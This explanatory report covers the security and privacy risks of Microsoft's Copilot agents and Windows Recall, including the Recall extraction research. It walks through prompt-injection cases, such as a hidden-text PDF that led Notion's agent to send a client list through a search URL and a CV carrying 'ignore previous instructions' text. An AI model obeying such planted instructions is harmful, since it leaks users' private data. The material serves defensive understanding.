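# Privacy and security concerns about Copilot agents that read files and act on Windows PCs

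## How an AI assistant on a PC can expose data or cause damage

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, available as an app on Windows 11. On 7 October 2026 Microsoft announced that, with the user's permission, the Copilot app will be able to read files and recent activity on a PC and carry out tasks there. The features are for Copilot+ PCs, which have the hardware to run AI models on the device. They were not released that day. The announcement, which a Windows forum reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, describes them in the future tense, and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*, reported that executives promised them "in the coming months". System administrators were "seeing red" at the idea of Copilot in the file system, according to the headline of *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot*, an article on the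 French site Developpez.com. Users had already complained about Copilot's constant presence in Windows, as Herrera (2026) noted in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, discussed the customer backlash of November 2025, when the head of Windows wrote about an "agentic OS". Many also remembered Recall, the Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots. There are also technical objections to the plan, starting with how such an assistant gets access to a file.

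### From a file to an answer

A language model takes in text and predicts the text that should follow. It cannot read files on the disk by itself, so before Copilot can answer a question about a contract in the Documents folder, other software has to find the contract, copy its words into the model's input next to the question, and run the model on that input.

Microsoft has at times separated finding a file from reading it. Microsoft explained in *Copilot on Windows* (2025) that the consumer Copilot app listed recent documents by looking in the standard Windows "Recent" folder, and uploaded a file to the chat when the user clicked on it. According to a repost of *Copilot on Windows*, the app did not scan the whole system or upload anything by itself. Two months later, Microsoft wrote in *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) that a new search experience returned the names of apps,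 files and settings without giving Copilot access to their content.

In that design the user picked the document, but under the October 2026 plan Copilot would pick the files. Herrera cites Microsoft's example, in which a user asks for everything needed to file taxes and Copilot collects the files from various parts of the laptop.

Privacy depends partly on where the model runs. A model on the PC can process a tax return without the text leaving the machine, whereas a cloud model needs the text sent to a server. Microsoft calls splitting the work between the PC and the cloud "hybrid intelligence". Processing the file on the PC does not by itself prevent the assistant from exposing its contents in later actions.

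### Agents and tools

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, files or apps. The surrounding software gives the AI model the task and a list of tools that can, for example, search for files, open them, run commands or fetch web pages. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details to use with it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the task is finished or the user stops it.

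In the tax example, the agent might search for "invoice", open one of the results, and then copy it to a new folder. The result of each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a sentence in the third document can change what the agent does with the fourth. The agent's tools can also be very general. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that models often write new code for each prompt, and that this code can read, act and chain operations together. Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that Microsoft announced in October 2025, instead clicks, types and scrolls through ordinary apps.

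### What a program may reach on Windows

Windows decides what a program can access mainly by which user's account it runs under. When a user signs in, Windows creates an access token that records the user's account and groups, and programs the user starts normally get a copy. Every file has an access control list that specifies which accounts may read or change it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the list. A word processor can therefore usually open any document its user can, even one it doesn't need.

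Some apps are exceptions and run with narrower rights, and an administrator's programs normally run with ordinary rights until the administrator approves more. Still, Windows separates users from each other far more strongly than it separates one user's programs. Recall's original 2024 design had this weakness. Any app on the machine could have extracted its unencrypted database, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

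People accept this arrangement because most software is predictable. A word processor does the same few things every day, but an agent's behaviour depends on the text it reads, and it may have the same access. In *MXC agent containment* (2026), a developer who worked on containing agents lists what one can read in an ordinary session: SSH keys (files that log their holder in to other computers), browser cookies (which can keep a website login alive) and tax returns. *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* (Chen, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the cloud-based workplace version, also often inherits the signed-in user's full access rights.

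The obvious remedy is to give the agent fewer rights than the user. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft proposed a separate account for agents. The user shares folders with that account, much as they would with a relative who uses the same PC. Another method is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Sandboxes vary in strength. A light one confines a single process to certain files and network addresses. A separate Windows session gives the agent its own desktop and clipboard. A small virtual machine uses hardware to isolate the agent. Microsoft was planning to add this in June 2026, citing research on models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

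A security boundary is a separation that the vendor commits to defend, so any way through it counts as a vulnerability. Not every sandbox comes with that commitment, which matters to buyers because a hole in one without it may be treated as a known limitation. Microsoft made the commitment for the agent workspace, the separate session in which it tested Copilot Actions. Its later sandbox system for agents, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), began without it. In Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, the analyst Mitch Ashley described the preview's containment as "not yet a security boundary".

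### Data exposure, prompt injection and unwanted actions

Data exposure means that private information reaches a person, company or program that its owner did not intend. This can happen without an attacker. For example, if a personnel department has shared a salary spreadsheet too widely, an employee who asks Microsoft 365 Copilot about pay may get figures from it. Exfiltration means sending data out of a device or account without the owner's consent. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that security researchers found an exfiltration flaw that exposed sign-in codes and sensitive emails.

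Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that it follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft also calls this "cross-prompt injection", or XPIA. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software scores CVs with a language model. One candidate adds invisible text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, but in this example the user is the recruiter, who is the victim of the attack.

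An agent can take unwanted actions on a PC even without an attack. For example, if a user asks an agent to remove duplicate holiday photos and it has the power to delete files, it might delete the originals by mistake.

The categories overlap because prompt injection can cause the harms in the other two. For example, a document containing malicious instructions could make an agent leak a file and then delete it.

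### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Engineers have fixed similar faults in older systems. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. According to *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024), engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now send the command and the typed values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command.

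A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that it processes, and predicts what comes next. It has no separate channel for instructions. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user, mark the document as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C likens a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so designers should limit what it can do.

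However, newer models are much harder to fool. *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (Willison, 2026) discusses a test that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, commissioned from an outside firm. The firm tested Claude Code, a coding agent, in a mode that checks actions automatically, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models in the test.

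That is strong evidence of progress, but it does not establish a security boundary. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it works. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", doubts that any such mode could catch a software package whose innocent-looking setup instructions fetch a second, malicious package. The test was also of Claude Code, so it provides little evidence of how Copilot on Windows would do.

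### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, the next best thing is to make the instruction useless to whoever planted it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
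- a way to send data out

An attack on Notion, a workplace notes app with AI agents, shows how the three combine. Abi Raghuram reported it in September 2025, and Willison describes the steps. The attacker prepares a PDF with white text on a white background, and the user only has to ask the agent to summarise it. The hidden text contains instructions to read the company's client list, join the names and revenue figures into one string, add the string to the end of a web address and pass that address to the search tool. When the tool requests the address, it sends the list to the attacker's server.

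An assistant with the features Microsoft announced in October would have the first capability because it is designed to read private files. The second is hard to avoid because a typical Downloads folder is full of documents that other people wrote. The third depends on which tools and network connections Microsoft allows. Common safeguards act on different parts of this combination, and several remove none of the three capabilities.

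| Safeguard | Part of the trifecta it removes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent account or selected folders | Some of the private data | Everything in the folders the user shares |
| Keeping outside files, emails and web pages away from the agent | Untrusted content | An agent that is much less useful |
| Blocking network access or limiting it to approved sites | The way out, wholly or partly | False answers, damage to local files, leaks through approved sites |
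| Sandbox with file and network rules | Some private data and some ways out | Whatever the rules permit, and escapes |
| Injection filters and model training | None; attacks succeed less often | Attacks in new wording |
| User approval of each sensitive step | None; the user may stop an attack | Users who approve without reading |
| Running the model on the PC | None; the model's input need not go to the cloud | Tools that can still send data |
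| Accepting only agents signed by a trusted source | None; it keeps out malicious agents | A trustworthy agent that reads a malicious file |

Restricting an agent to certain folders offers only limited protection. In the Copilot Actions preview, Microsoft planned to give the agent access to folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. People keep private files in these folders, and Downloads also holds files from strangers.

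Willison has little faith in filters, because a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks still lets a persistent attacker through. It is generally easiest to remove the agent's means of sending data out. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT in June 2026 with an optional Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests, though it acknowledged that injected text could still distort an answer. Partial limits can also leak data. Claude's web tool would open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Willison recounts that Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out a user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

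The evidence that approval prompts protect home users is poor. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent of those actions, but would still have let through about one in nine.

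Under a stricter rule, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model would drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the rights one would give that stranger. The rule is appealing but hard to reconcile with an assistant whose selling point is that it can read the email, find the matching file and act on both.

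The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent with no network connection cannot send the tax return to anyone, but it can still overwrite the file because of a planted instruction or a mistake. Protecting against that requires backups and limits on what the agent is allowed to change.

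## Windows Recall from 2024 to 2026

Unlike an agent, Recall does not carry out tasks, so a planted instruction cannot make it delete a file or send an email. It has only one of the three capabilities in the lethal trifecta, access to private data, but it collects an unusually large amount of that data. Researchers and Microsoft began arguing in 2024 about who could read the data, and they still disagreed in 2026.

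### What Microsoft announced in May 2024

Microsoft introduced Recall on 20 May 2024 with the first Copilot+ PCs. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft compared it to a private "photographic memory". Recall is meant to help people find things they remember seeing when they have forgotten where they saw them. *Retrace your steps with Recall* gives the example of a user who has forgotten the name of a Korean restaurant that a friend mentioned. The user describes it in ordinary words, and Recall searches everything that has been on the screen, including chats, websites and documents.

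Recall saved a snapshot of the screen every five seconds while the screen kept changing, according to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. That is up to 5,760 snapshots in an eight-hour day. Software on the PC then used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from each snapshot and stored it in a database. AI models also analysed the images, so a search for "red barn" could find a photo of one. On a PC with 256 GB of storage, Recall set aside 25 GB by default. That was enough for about three months of snapshots, according to *Microsoft recall ai explorer windows 11 surface event*, a Verge article copied on the site techyes. When the space ran out, Recall deleted the oldest snapshots.

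All of this happened on the PC. Microsoft promised that it would not receive the snapshots or use them to train AI, which removed one privacy risk. But Recall left out little besides copy-protected material and private windows in some browsers. Microsoft warned in its FAQ, which the security researcher Kevin Beaumont quoted on social media, that Recall "will not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers".

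Microsoft also planned to turn Recall on by default. Buyers of a new PC would have had to click through the setup options to switch it off, and companies would have had to disable it on their employees' machines. Microsoft called the feature optional, which Beaumont considered misleading.

### Who could read the database

Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, obtained Recall before its release and ran it on a PC without the required AI chip. He described the results in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, which Willison (2024) summarised on 1 June. Recall kept the text from its snapshots in an ordinary database file in the user's folder, and the user's programs could open that file without administrator rights. Beaumont also reported reading the data from another account on the same PC, although Microsoft had said that only the user could access it.

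Disk encryption did not prevent this, although many people assumed it would. Windows PCs often encrypt the whole disk, which protects the data if someone steals a laptop that is switched off. Once the user signs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the user runs, including malware. Some people were also reassured by a video in which Windows asked for approval before two Microsoft engineers opened the Recall folder. Beaumont replied that Microsoft does not treat this prompt as a security boundary.

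Beaumont then tested Recall with an infostealer, a type of malware that automatically collects passwords and other valuable data. He used one already in circulation, on a PC with Microsoft's business security software, Defender for Endpoint. Defender detected the infostealer, but its automatic response took more than ten minutes, and by then the Recall data had left the PC.

The theft was quick because text takes up little space. Several days of Beaumont's activity came to about 90 kilobytes. At that rate, three months would fit into two or three megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. Beaumont built a website where anyone could upload a stolen Recall database and search it, but he withheld the technical details to give Microsoft time to act.

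A common objection was that an attacker who can run programs on a PC can read the user's files and record what they type with or without Recall. Beaumont answered that criminals who infect thousands of PCs don't study each victim, and instead collect whatever their software can find automatically. Recall would have given them months of each victim's activity, already converted to text and sorted by application. It also kept copies of things the user had never saved, and of things they had deliberately deleted, such as WhatsApp or Signal messages.

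Beaumont also worried about people who share a home. Privacy specialists he had spoken to feared that an abusive partner could use Recall to look through someone's activity. The partner would not need to hack the PC if they knew how to sign in.

Alexander Hagenah, an executive director at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX Group, released a free tool called TotalRecall. It automatically extracted and displayed Recall's data, according to a WIRED report cited by RubicOnline. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the tool's project page to 3 June 2024. Anyone with a suitable PC could now use the tool to check Beaumont's claim.

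Within days of the May announcement, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said it was making enquiries with Microsoft to understand how Recall would protect users' privacy. Such enquiries are requests for information and do not mean that the regulator has found a breach of the law.

### Opt-in and delay

Microsoft announced the first changes on 7 June 2024, eleven days before the planned release. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to set up Windows Hello, the Windows system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and confirm their presence before searching. Microsoft also said that it had encrypted the search database and that Recall would decrypt snapshots only after the user had signed in with Windows Hello.

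Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) appeared the same day and described the existing database as "trivially easy to steal". Microsoft, however, said in its post that encryption prevented even administrators from seeing other users' snapshots, which did not match Beaumont's findings in the pre-release software.

On 13 June, Microsoft postponed the release as well. Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, in which volunteers test unfinished versions of Windows. The first Copilot+ PCs therefore went on sale on 18 June without Recall, which Microsoft had used to promote them.

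### The redesign of September 2024

Microsoft published a new design for Recall on 27 September 2024, in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture*. Besides encrypting the database, Microsoft had to control when and where software could use the encryption keys, because malware running as the user might otherwise have used Windows to decrypt the database.

Recall now encrypts each snapshot with its own key and also encrypts the search index, which can reveal what was in the snapshots. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the PC, protects the keys, and Recall links them to the user's Windows Hello identity. Other people with accounts on the PC cannot use them.

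Recall decrypts data in a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave. This is an area of memory that the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, isolates from the rest of the system. According to Microsoft, neither an administrator nor the kernel, the core of Windows, can read its contents. The enclave also holds Recall's security settings and resets them to safe values if it detects tampering.

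The user unlocks the enclave with Windows Hello. They must first register a face or fingerprint, and can then use a PIN if the camera or fingerprint reader breaks. Each authorisation expires after a time, and Recall limits how quickly software can send it requests.

In the restaurant example, the user opens Recall and looks at the camera. Windows Hello recognises them and authorises the enclave to use the keys. The user types a description, and the enclave searches the index and decrypts the matching snapshots. A background service then passes the results to the Recall window. Windows protects this service from interference the same way it protects antivirus software. The Recall window has no such protection and runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft's description of the design calls the window "untrusted". Once a snapshot reaches the window, it is a readable picture in the memory of an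 ordinary program.

Microsoft also added a filter for sensitive information, which is on by default. It uses technology from Purview, Microsoft's data protection product for businesses, and is meant to reduce the number of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers that Recall stores. Users can exclude apps and websites, delete snapshots, and limit how long Recall keeps them.

These exclusions have gaps, some of which Microsoft lists in *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Website filtering works only in supported browsers, and only for the page in the open tab. Parts of an excluded website, such as a bank's, can still appear in a snapshot, for example if another page embeds them or if they show up in the browser's history.

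Users can remove Recall through the list of optional Windows features. David Weston, who was in charge of Windows security, told SecurityWeek that users could "remove it completely", which addressed a common fear that a later update would quietly switch Recall on.

Microsoft said that its security team had spent months trying to break the new design and that an outside firm, which it did not name, had also tested it.

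### Testing and general release

The rebuilt Recall reached Windows Insiders in November 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft enhanced Recall security, but will it be enough?*. At first it ran only on Copilot+ PCs with Qualcomm Snapdragon chips, but Microsoft extended the test to PCs with AMD and Intel chips in December.

Microsoft made Recall generally available in April 2025, almost a year after announcing it, and any owner of a Copilot+ PC could then turn it on. PC Gamer's *Microsoft Recall finally launches for AI PC users* noted that few people owned a PC that could run it. A year later, fewer than 10 per cent of Windows 11 PCs could do so, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall* (2026). Microsoft's support page still labelled Recall a preview in July 2026.

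The rules for workplaces changed the most. In May 2024, Microsoft planned to leave Recall on unless a company disabled it. By 2025, Windows removed it by default from organisation-managed PCs, according to the later version of *Manage Recall*. An administrator can make Recall available to employees but cannot start saving snapshots for them, so an employer cannot use this setting to start surveillance without the employee's agreement.

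On 14 April 2025, shortly before Recall's general release, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable" problems of security, legality and privacy. GeekWire reports that the office strongly urged the university's Windows administrators to disable it.

### What the filter missed

Journalists tested the sensitive-information filter before and after the general release. In December 2024, gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* reported on a test of the Insider version. Recall skipped the payment details at two online shops. But when the tester made a web page with a form asking for a credit card number and typed one in, Recall saved it.

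The Register repeated the exercise in August 2025 on a Copilot+ laptop, and The BL:UF describes some of the results. The filter worked when the tester added a card on Microsoft's shopping site, and it hid a bank account's number and routing code. But Recall saved the bank's homepage and the screens showing the account balance and deposits. The Register concluded that the filter failed "in many cases", according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers*.

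Microsoft never said that the filter would hide bank balances, so saving one is a limit of the design. Missing a password, card number or national ID number is more serious, because the filter is supposed to catch those. Microsoft promised only that the filter "helps reduce" how many of these Recall stores, but a user who sees a setting for filtering sensitive information may reasonably expect more.

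Nobody has published a failure rate for the filter. The journalists tested it on a small number of screens, some of which they had designed to fool it. Chipp.in describes a test in which Recall skipped most of the sensitive screens and the tester needed "a little bit of trickery" to get it to save the rest. These tests show that users cannot rely on the filter, but not how often it would fail in a normal week.

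A filter like this also has to recognise private information from its appearance, which is difficult. A sixteen-digit card number is easier to identify in a shop's payment form than in a document. Much of what people want to keep private, such as a message about a divorce or a medical diagnosis, has no recognisable format.

Chipp.in also reports that Recall does not block remote-desktop software, so someone controlling the PC from another computer can access the snapshots, although they still have to authenticate. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025) warns about people who know or can guess the user's PIN. A partner or colleague may find it much easier to learn a PIN than to install malware.

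### Other people's messages

The owner of a PC chooses whether to turn on Recall, but the snapshots also show what other people have written to them. Proton, which sells privacy software, gives the example of a WhatsApp chat with a friend, who has not agreed to the recording and has no way of knowing about it. Kaspersky points out that Recall can also save photos that the sender set to disappear after one viewing.

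Anyone who receives a message can already take a screenshot of it, and no messaging app can stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Recall differs because it saves what is on the screen automatically, while people usually take screenshots of particular messages for a reason. A recipient with no wish to keep a friend's secrets may therefore end up with a searchable copy of them. If malware later steals that copy, the friend loses their privacy because of a setting on the recipient's PC.

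Businesses face the same difficulty with their customers' data. If an insurance company employee views claims on a PC with Recall, the snapshots contain those claims. Beaumont warned in 2024 that criminals could assemble customer records from such PCs without breaking into the company's systems, and that the company might not notice. He also argued that the company would be responsible for this data because the processing happened on its devices, not Microsoft's.

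Three software makers acted in 2025 to protect their users from Recall without waiting for Microsoft. The encrypted messaging app Signal was the first, in May. Recall does not save copy-protected video, and Signal's Windows app began using the same protection for its own window, so that Recall and other screenshot tools capture only a blank area. Signal turned this on by default in Windows 11 but let users switch it off, because it can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers used by people with poor eyesight.

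The Brave browser used a different exception in July. Recall ignores private browsing windows, so Brave began reporting all of its windows to Windows as private. The ad blocker AdGuard added a setting that disables Recall.

These blocks solve only part of the problem. Signal's block protects a message when the recipient reads it in the Windows app with the setting on, but not the same text in an email. The blocks in Signal and Brave also depend on Windows respecting the exceptions, which app makers cannot enforce. A commenter on Schneier's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) compared this to relying on a fox to guard a henhouse, though there is no evidence that Microsoft has ignored the exceptions.

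Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from recalling* also discusses the danger for people who share a computer or have malware on theirs. A journalist with a confidential source needs to know whether anyone in the conversation uses Recall, and the source may not know to ask.

### TotalRecall Reloaded

In 2026, Hagenah found a way to get data out of the redesigned version of Recall. His new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, targets the program that receives and displays the snapshots after the enclave has decrypted them. He did not break the encryption or the enclave, and praised both.

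The attack works because one program can often insert its own code into another program running under the same Windows account. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that the display program has no special defences against this. Once inside, the attacker's code can request snapshots through the channels the display program normally uses, and Recall treats the requests as if they came from the user.

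To do this, the attacker needs to run a program in the user's account, for example by tricking the user into installing malware, but does not need administrator rights. The program must then wait until the user opens Recall and signs in with Windows Hello. In CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026), Hagenah says the tool "silently holds the door open behind you" and then extracts everything Recall has captured. This includes the screenshots, the text Recall recognised in them and information such as when it took them.

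According to iTnews, Hagenah could also extract screenshots and read some of the accompanying information without the user signing in through Windows Hello. He could delete Recall's data from an ordinary user account without that sign-in too, which might help an intruder remove evidence.

Beaumont tested the current version separately and wrote on 11 March 2026 that "you can just read the database as a user process". He added that the database contained undisclosed fields for tracking the user's activity, and that his security software had raised no alert.

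Hagenah sent Microsoft his findings and the source code on 6 March. Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April. It told him that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall" and did not bypass a security boundary. Weston, by then a corporate vice president, publicly defended the decision, calling the access consistent with "intended protections and existing controls".

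Hagenah published the tool later that month. He said this would give makers of security software a head start on detecting such attacks, though it also gave attackers a working example. He is keeping some other flaws secret until Microsoft fixes them, according to GeekWire.

### Whether this is a vulnerability

Microsoft's position follows from how weakly Windows separates programs run by the same user. Hagenah's tool does not gain administrator rights or read another user's data. If Microsoft classified the attack as a vulnerability, it would have to explain why the same technique is not one when used against an email program, which may also contain years of private messages.

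But Microsoft had promised more for Recall than it does for an email program. In September 2024, it wrote that the time limit on each authorisation "restricts attempts by latent malware" to "ride along" when the user signs in. Latent malware is already on the PC, waiting for an opportunity, as Hagenah's tool does. Microsoft can fairly reply that "restricts" does not mean "prevents", and that the same document calls the display program untrusted. But the document also compares the enclave to a locked box, and few readers would have concluded from this that malware could take all the data inside whenever the user unlocked it.

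The redesign made some attacks much harder, though how much it helps depends on the attacker. Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database* quotes Ars Technica's view that the new version was "a big improvement".

| Who wants the snapshots | Original version, 2024 | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a laptop that is switched off | Disk encryption blocks access | Disk encryption and Recall's own keys block access |
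| Another user of the same PC | Could read the database, in Beaumont's test | Cannot use the keys, according to Microsoft |
| Malware in the user's account, before the user opens Recall | Could copy everything | Can get some screenshots and other information, according to Hagenah |
| Malware in the user's account, after the user opens Recall | Could copy everything | Can copy everything, according to Hagenah |
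| Someone at the PC who knows the user's PIN | Could open Recall | Can open Recall if it accepts the PIN as a fallback |

Malware is the most important of these for most people, because criminals can spread it to thousands of PCs at once. Recall increases how much a victim can lose. Malware can normally record the screen only from the day it arrives, but if the victim uses Recall, it can also get pictures of the previous three months, including messages the victim has since deleted. People who argue that malware can already see everything overlook this difference.

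Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could block his technique fairly easily by protecting the display program against code injection. Microsoft already gives similar protection to the background service that handles the snapshots. A more lasting solution would keep the decrypted snapshots inside a protected area even while they are on the screen, but this would take much more work. An attacker could still take screenshots, but would get only what the user was looking at, not the whole archive.

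Microsoft's answer is defensible on the narrow question, because Hagenah's main attack does not cross a security boundary under Microsoft's own rules. But Hagenah has the better case on the question that matters to users. As he says in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early."

The screenshots that Hagenah obtained without Windows Hello are harder for Microsoft to explain. Microsoft wrote in 2024, without allowing for exceptions, that snapshots "are available only after you authenticate". However, iTnews describes this finding as separate from the report that Microsoft closed in April, so Microsoft's reply may not have been about it. It is also unclear how many screenshots an attacker could get this way.

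There is little evidence so far that criminals have stolen Recall data. GeekWire says malicious hackers have already written code to do this and cites Beaumont for the method, but Beaumont's 2024 post describes his own experiments. Hagenah considers mass attacks less likely than targeted ones, because few PCs can run Recall and users have to turn it on. Someone who wants to spy on a particular executive or activist would have more reason to make the effort.

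### Recall in late 2026

Microsoft seems to have been disappointed with Recall even before Hagenah's second tool appeared. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered the current version a failure, was looking for ways to develop the idea further, and might drop the name. Microsoft did not confirm this. When GeekWire asked Microsoft about its plans in April, its representatives pointed to two old blog posts, one from September 2024. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) listed Recall among many complaints about AI in Windows.

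Microsoft was also phasing out the "Copilot+ PC" brand, which it had launched with Recall. It no longer used the name to sell its latest Surface computers, as Giret (2026) reported in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*. This marketing change did not remove Recall from the PCs that had it.

In autumn 2026, Recall was still part of Windows 11 on Copilot+ PCs and still off by default. Microsoft had not announced a change to the part of the design that Hagenah attacked. Microsoft was testing Context Vault, a separate app that saves only what the user adds, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

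## Copilot Actions and the agent workspace, October 2025 to spring 2026

Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for Windows on 16 October 2025. While Recall stores a record of what has been on the screen, Copilot Actions was meant to work on the user's files directly. A web version from May 2025 could book a restaurant table or order groceries. The new version would also use the apps on a Windows 11 PC to update documents, organise files and send emails. Microsoft suggested using it to sort holiday photos or extract information from a PDF.

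Nobody outside Microsoft could use Copilot Actions until 17 November 2025, when Microsoft began releasing it gradually to Windows Insiders everywhere except the European Economic Area. It was part of Copilot Labs, the programme for trying experimental features in the consumer Copilot app. Microsoft limited it at first to "a narrow set of use cases".

### A second desktop for the agent

Testers started a task by selecting "Take Action" in the Copilot app and describing what they wanted. They could also attach files or a folder. Copilot then created a separate desktop and worked there by clicking and typing. Testers could keep using the PC, check the agent's progress, or take over.

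Copilot Actions and the agent workspace worked only after someone turned on a Windows setting called "Experimental agentic features", which was off by default. According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so turned it on for everyone who used the PC. The setting, which had no AI of its own, let Windows create accounts for agents and the agent workspace, the separate session in which they ran.

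The separate account is the most useful protection in this design, because the agent can open only what Windows shares with that account. Copilot could get access to read and change files in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders in the user's profile. It could also open folders that every account on the PC can open, and use any app installed for all users. It needed the user's authorisation for anything else.

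SSH keys and browser cookies are normally stored in other parts of the user's profile, where the agent's account could not read them, but a tax return in Documents had no such protection. The account had only standard rights, so the agent could not act as an administrator.

It's FOSS, a Linux news site, compared the workspace unfavourably with Windows Sandbox, an existing feature that runs programs in isolation and erases everything when the user closes it. The agent accounts persisted between sessions and kept their folder access, so a permission given for one task still applied to later ones. Microsoft used a separate session because it needed less memory and processing power than a full virtual machine.

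Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), published the day after the Insider release, introduced agent connectors, which give agents a faster way to find files than clicking through apps. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI models to other software. For example, an agent can send a description of a file to the File Explorer connector and get back a file that matches. Each request passes through a Windows component that checks which agent sent it, applies the permissions and records the exchange. The connectors were in public preview, so developers could try them before Microsoft had finished them.

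In one of Microsoft's examples of the connector's convenience, Anthropic's Claude could use it to collect meeting notes and status updates, write a project summary and send it through Outlook. This combines access to private files with a way to send data out. If a stranger wrote one of the documents, all three parts of the lethal trifecta are present.

### Microsoft's principles and the preview

On the support page, Microsoft also set out rules that agents on Windows ought to follow. Some were stricter than anything in the preview.

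| Microsoft's principle | What testers got by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| "Users approve all queries for user data as well as actions taken" | A request for folder access, which users could answer once and for all; approval of some sensitive steps |
| An agent's permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound" | One permission for all six folders, with an option that had no time limit |
| Users should be able to review and approve a plan and monitor its execution | A view of the agent's progress and a way to take over |
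| Windows should be able to check an agent's actions against a tamper-evident log | Event logs of important connector activity, for company administrators |

A tamper-evident log shows whether someone has altered it. The website It's FOSS reported that Windows already logged all of an agent's actions, but the support page presented the log as a goal. The agent's separate account does help with record-keeping, because Windows can distinguish the agent's changes to files from the user's. Microsoft said that this separate identity made it possible to audit everything an agent did. An audit helps a company work out what went wrong, but it comes too late to prevent a file from being stolen, and home users are unlikely to read event logs.

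Previews normally fall short of their principles, and Microsoft said it would add more detailed controls before general release. But anyone who read the principles as a description of the product would have thought it safer than it was.

### The warning of November 2025

Microsoft also warned on the support page that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate", or make things up, and that cross-prompt injection could lead to "unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation".

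News sites reported the warning within days of the Insider release. Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* (2025) appeared on 19 November, and SecurityWeek also quoted the warning. Microsoft had been open about the risk from the start, using the same words in the 16 October post that explained the security of Copilot Actions. The warning attracted more attention in November because testers could now install the feature. It described what could happen and included no report of an attack on Copilot Actions.

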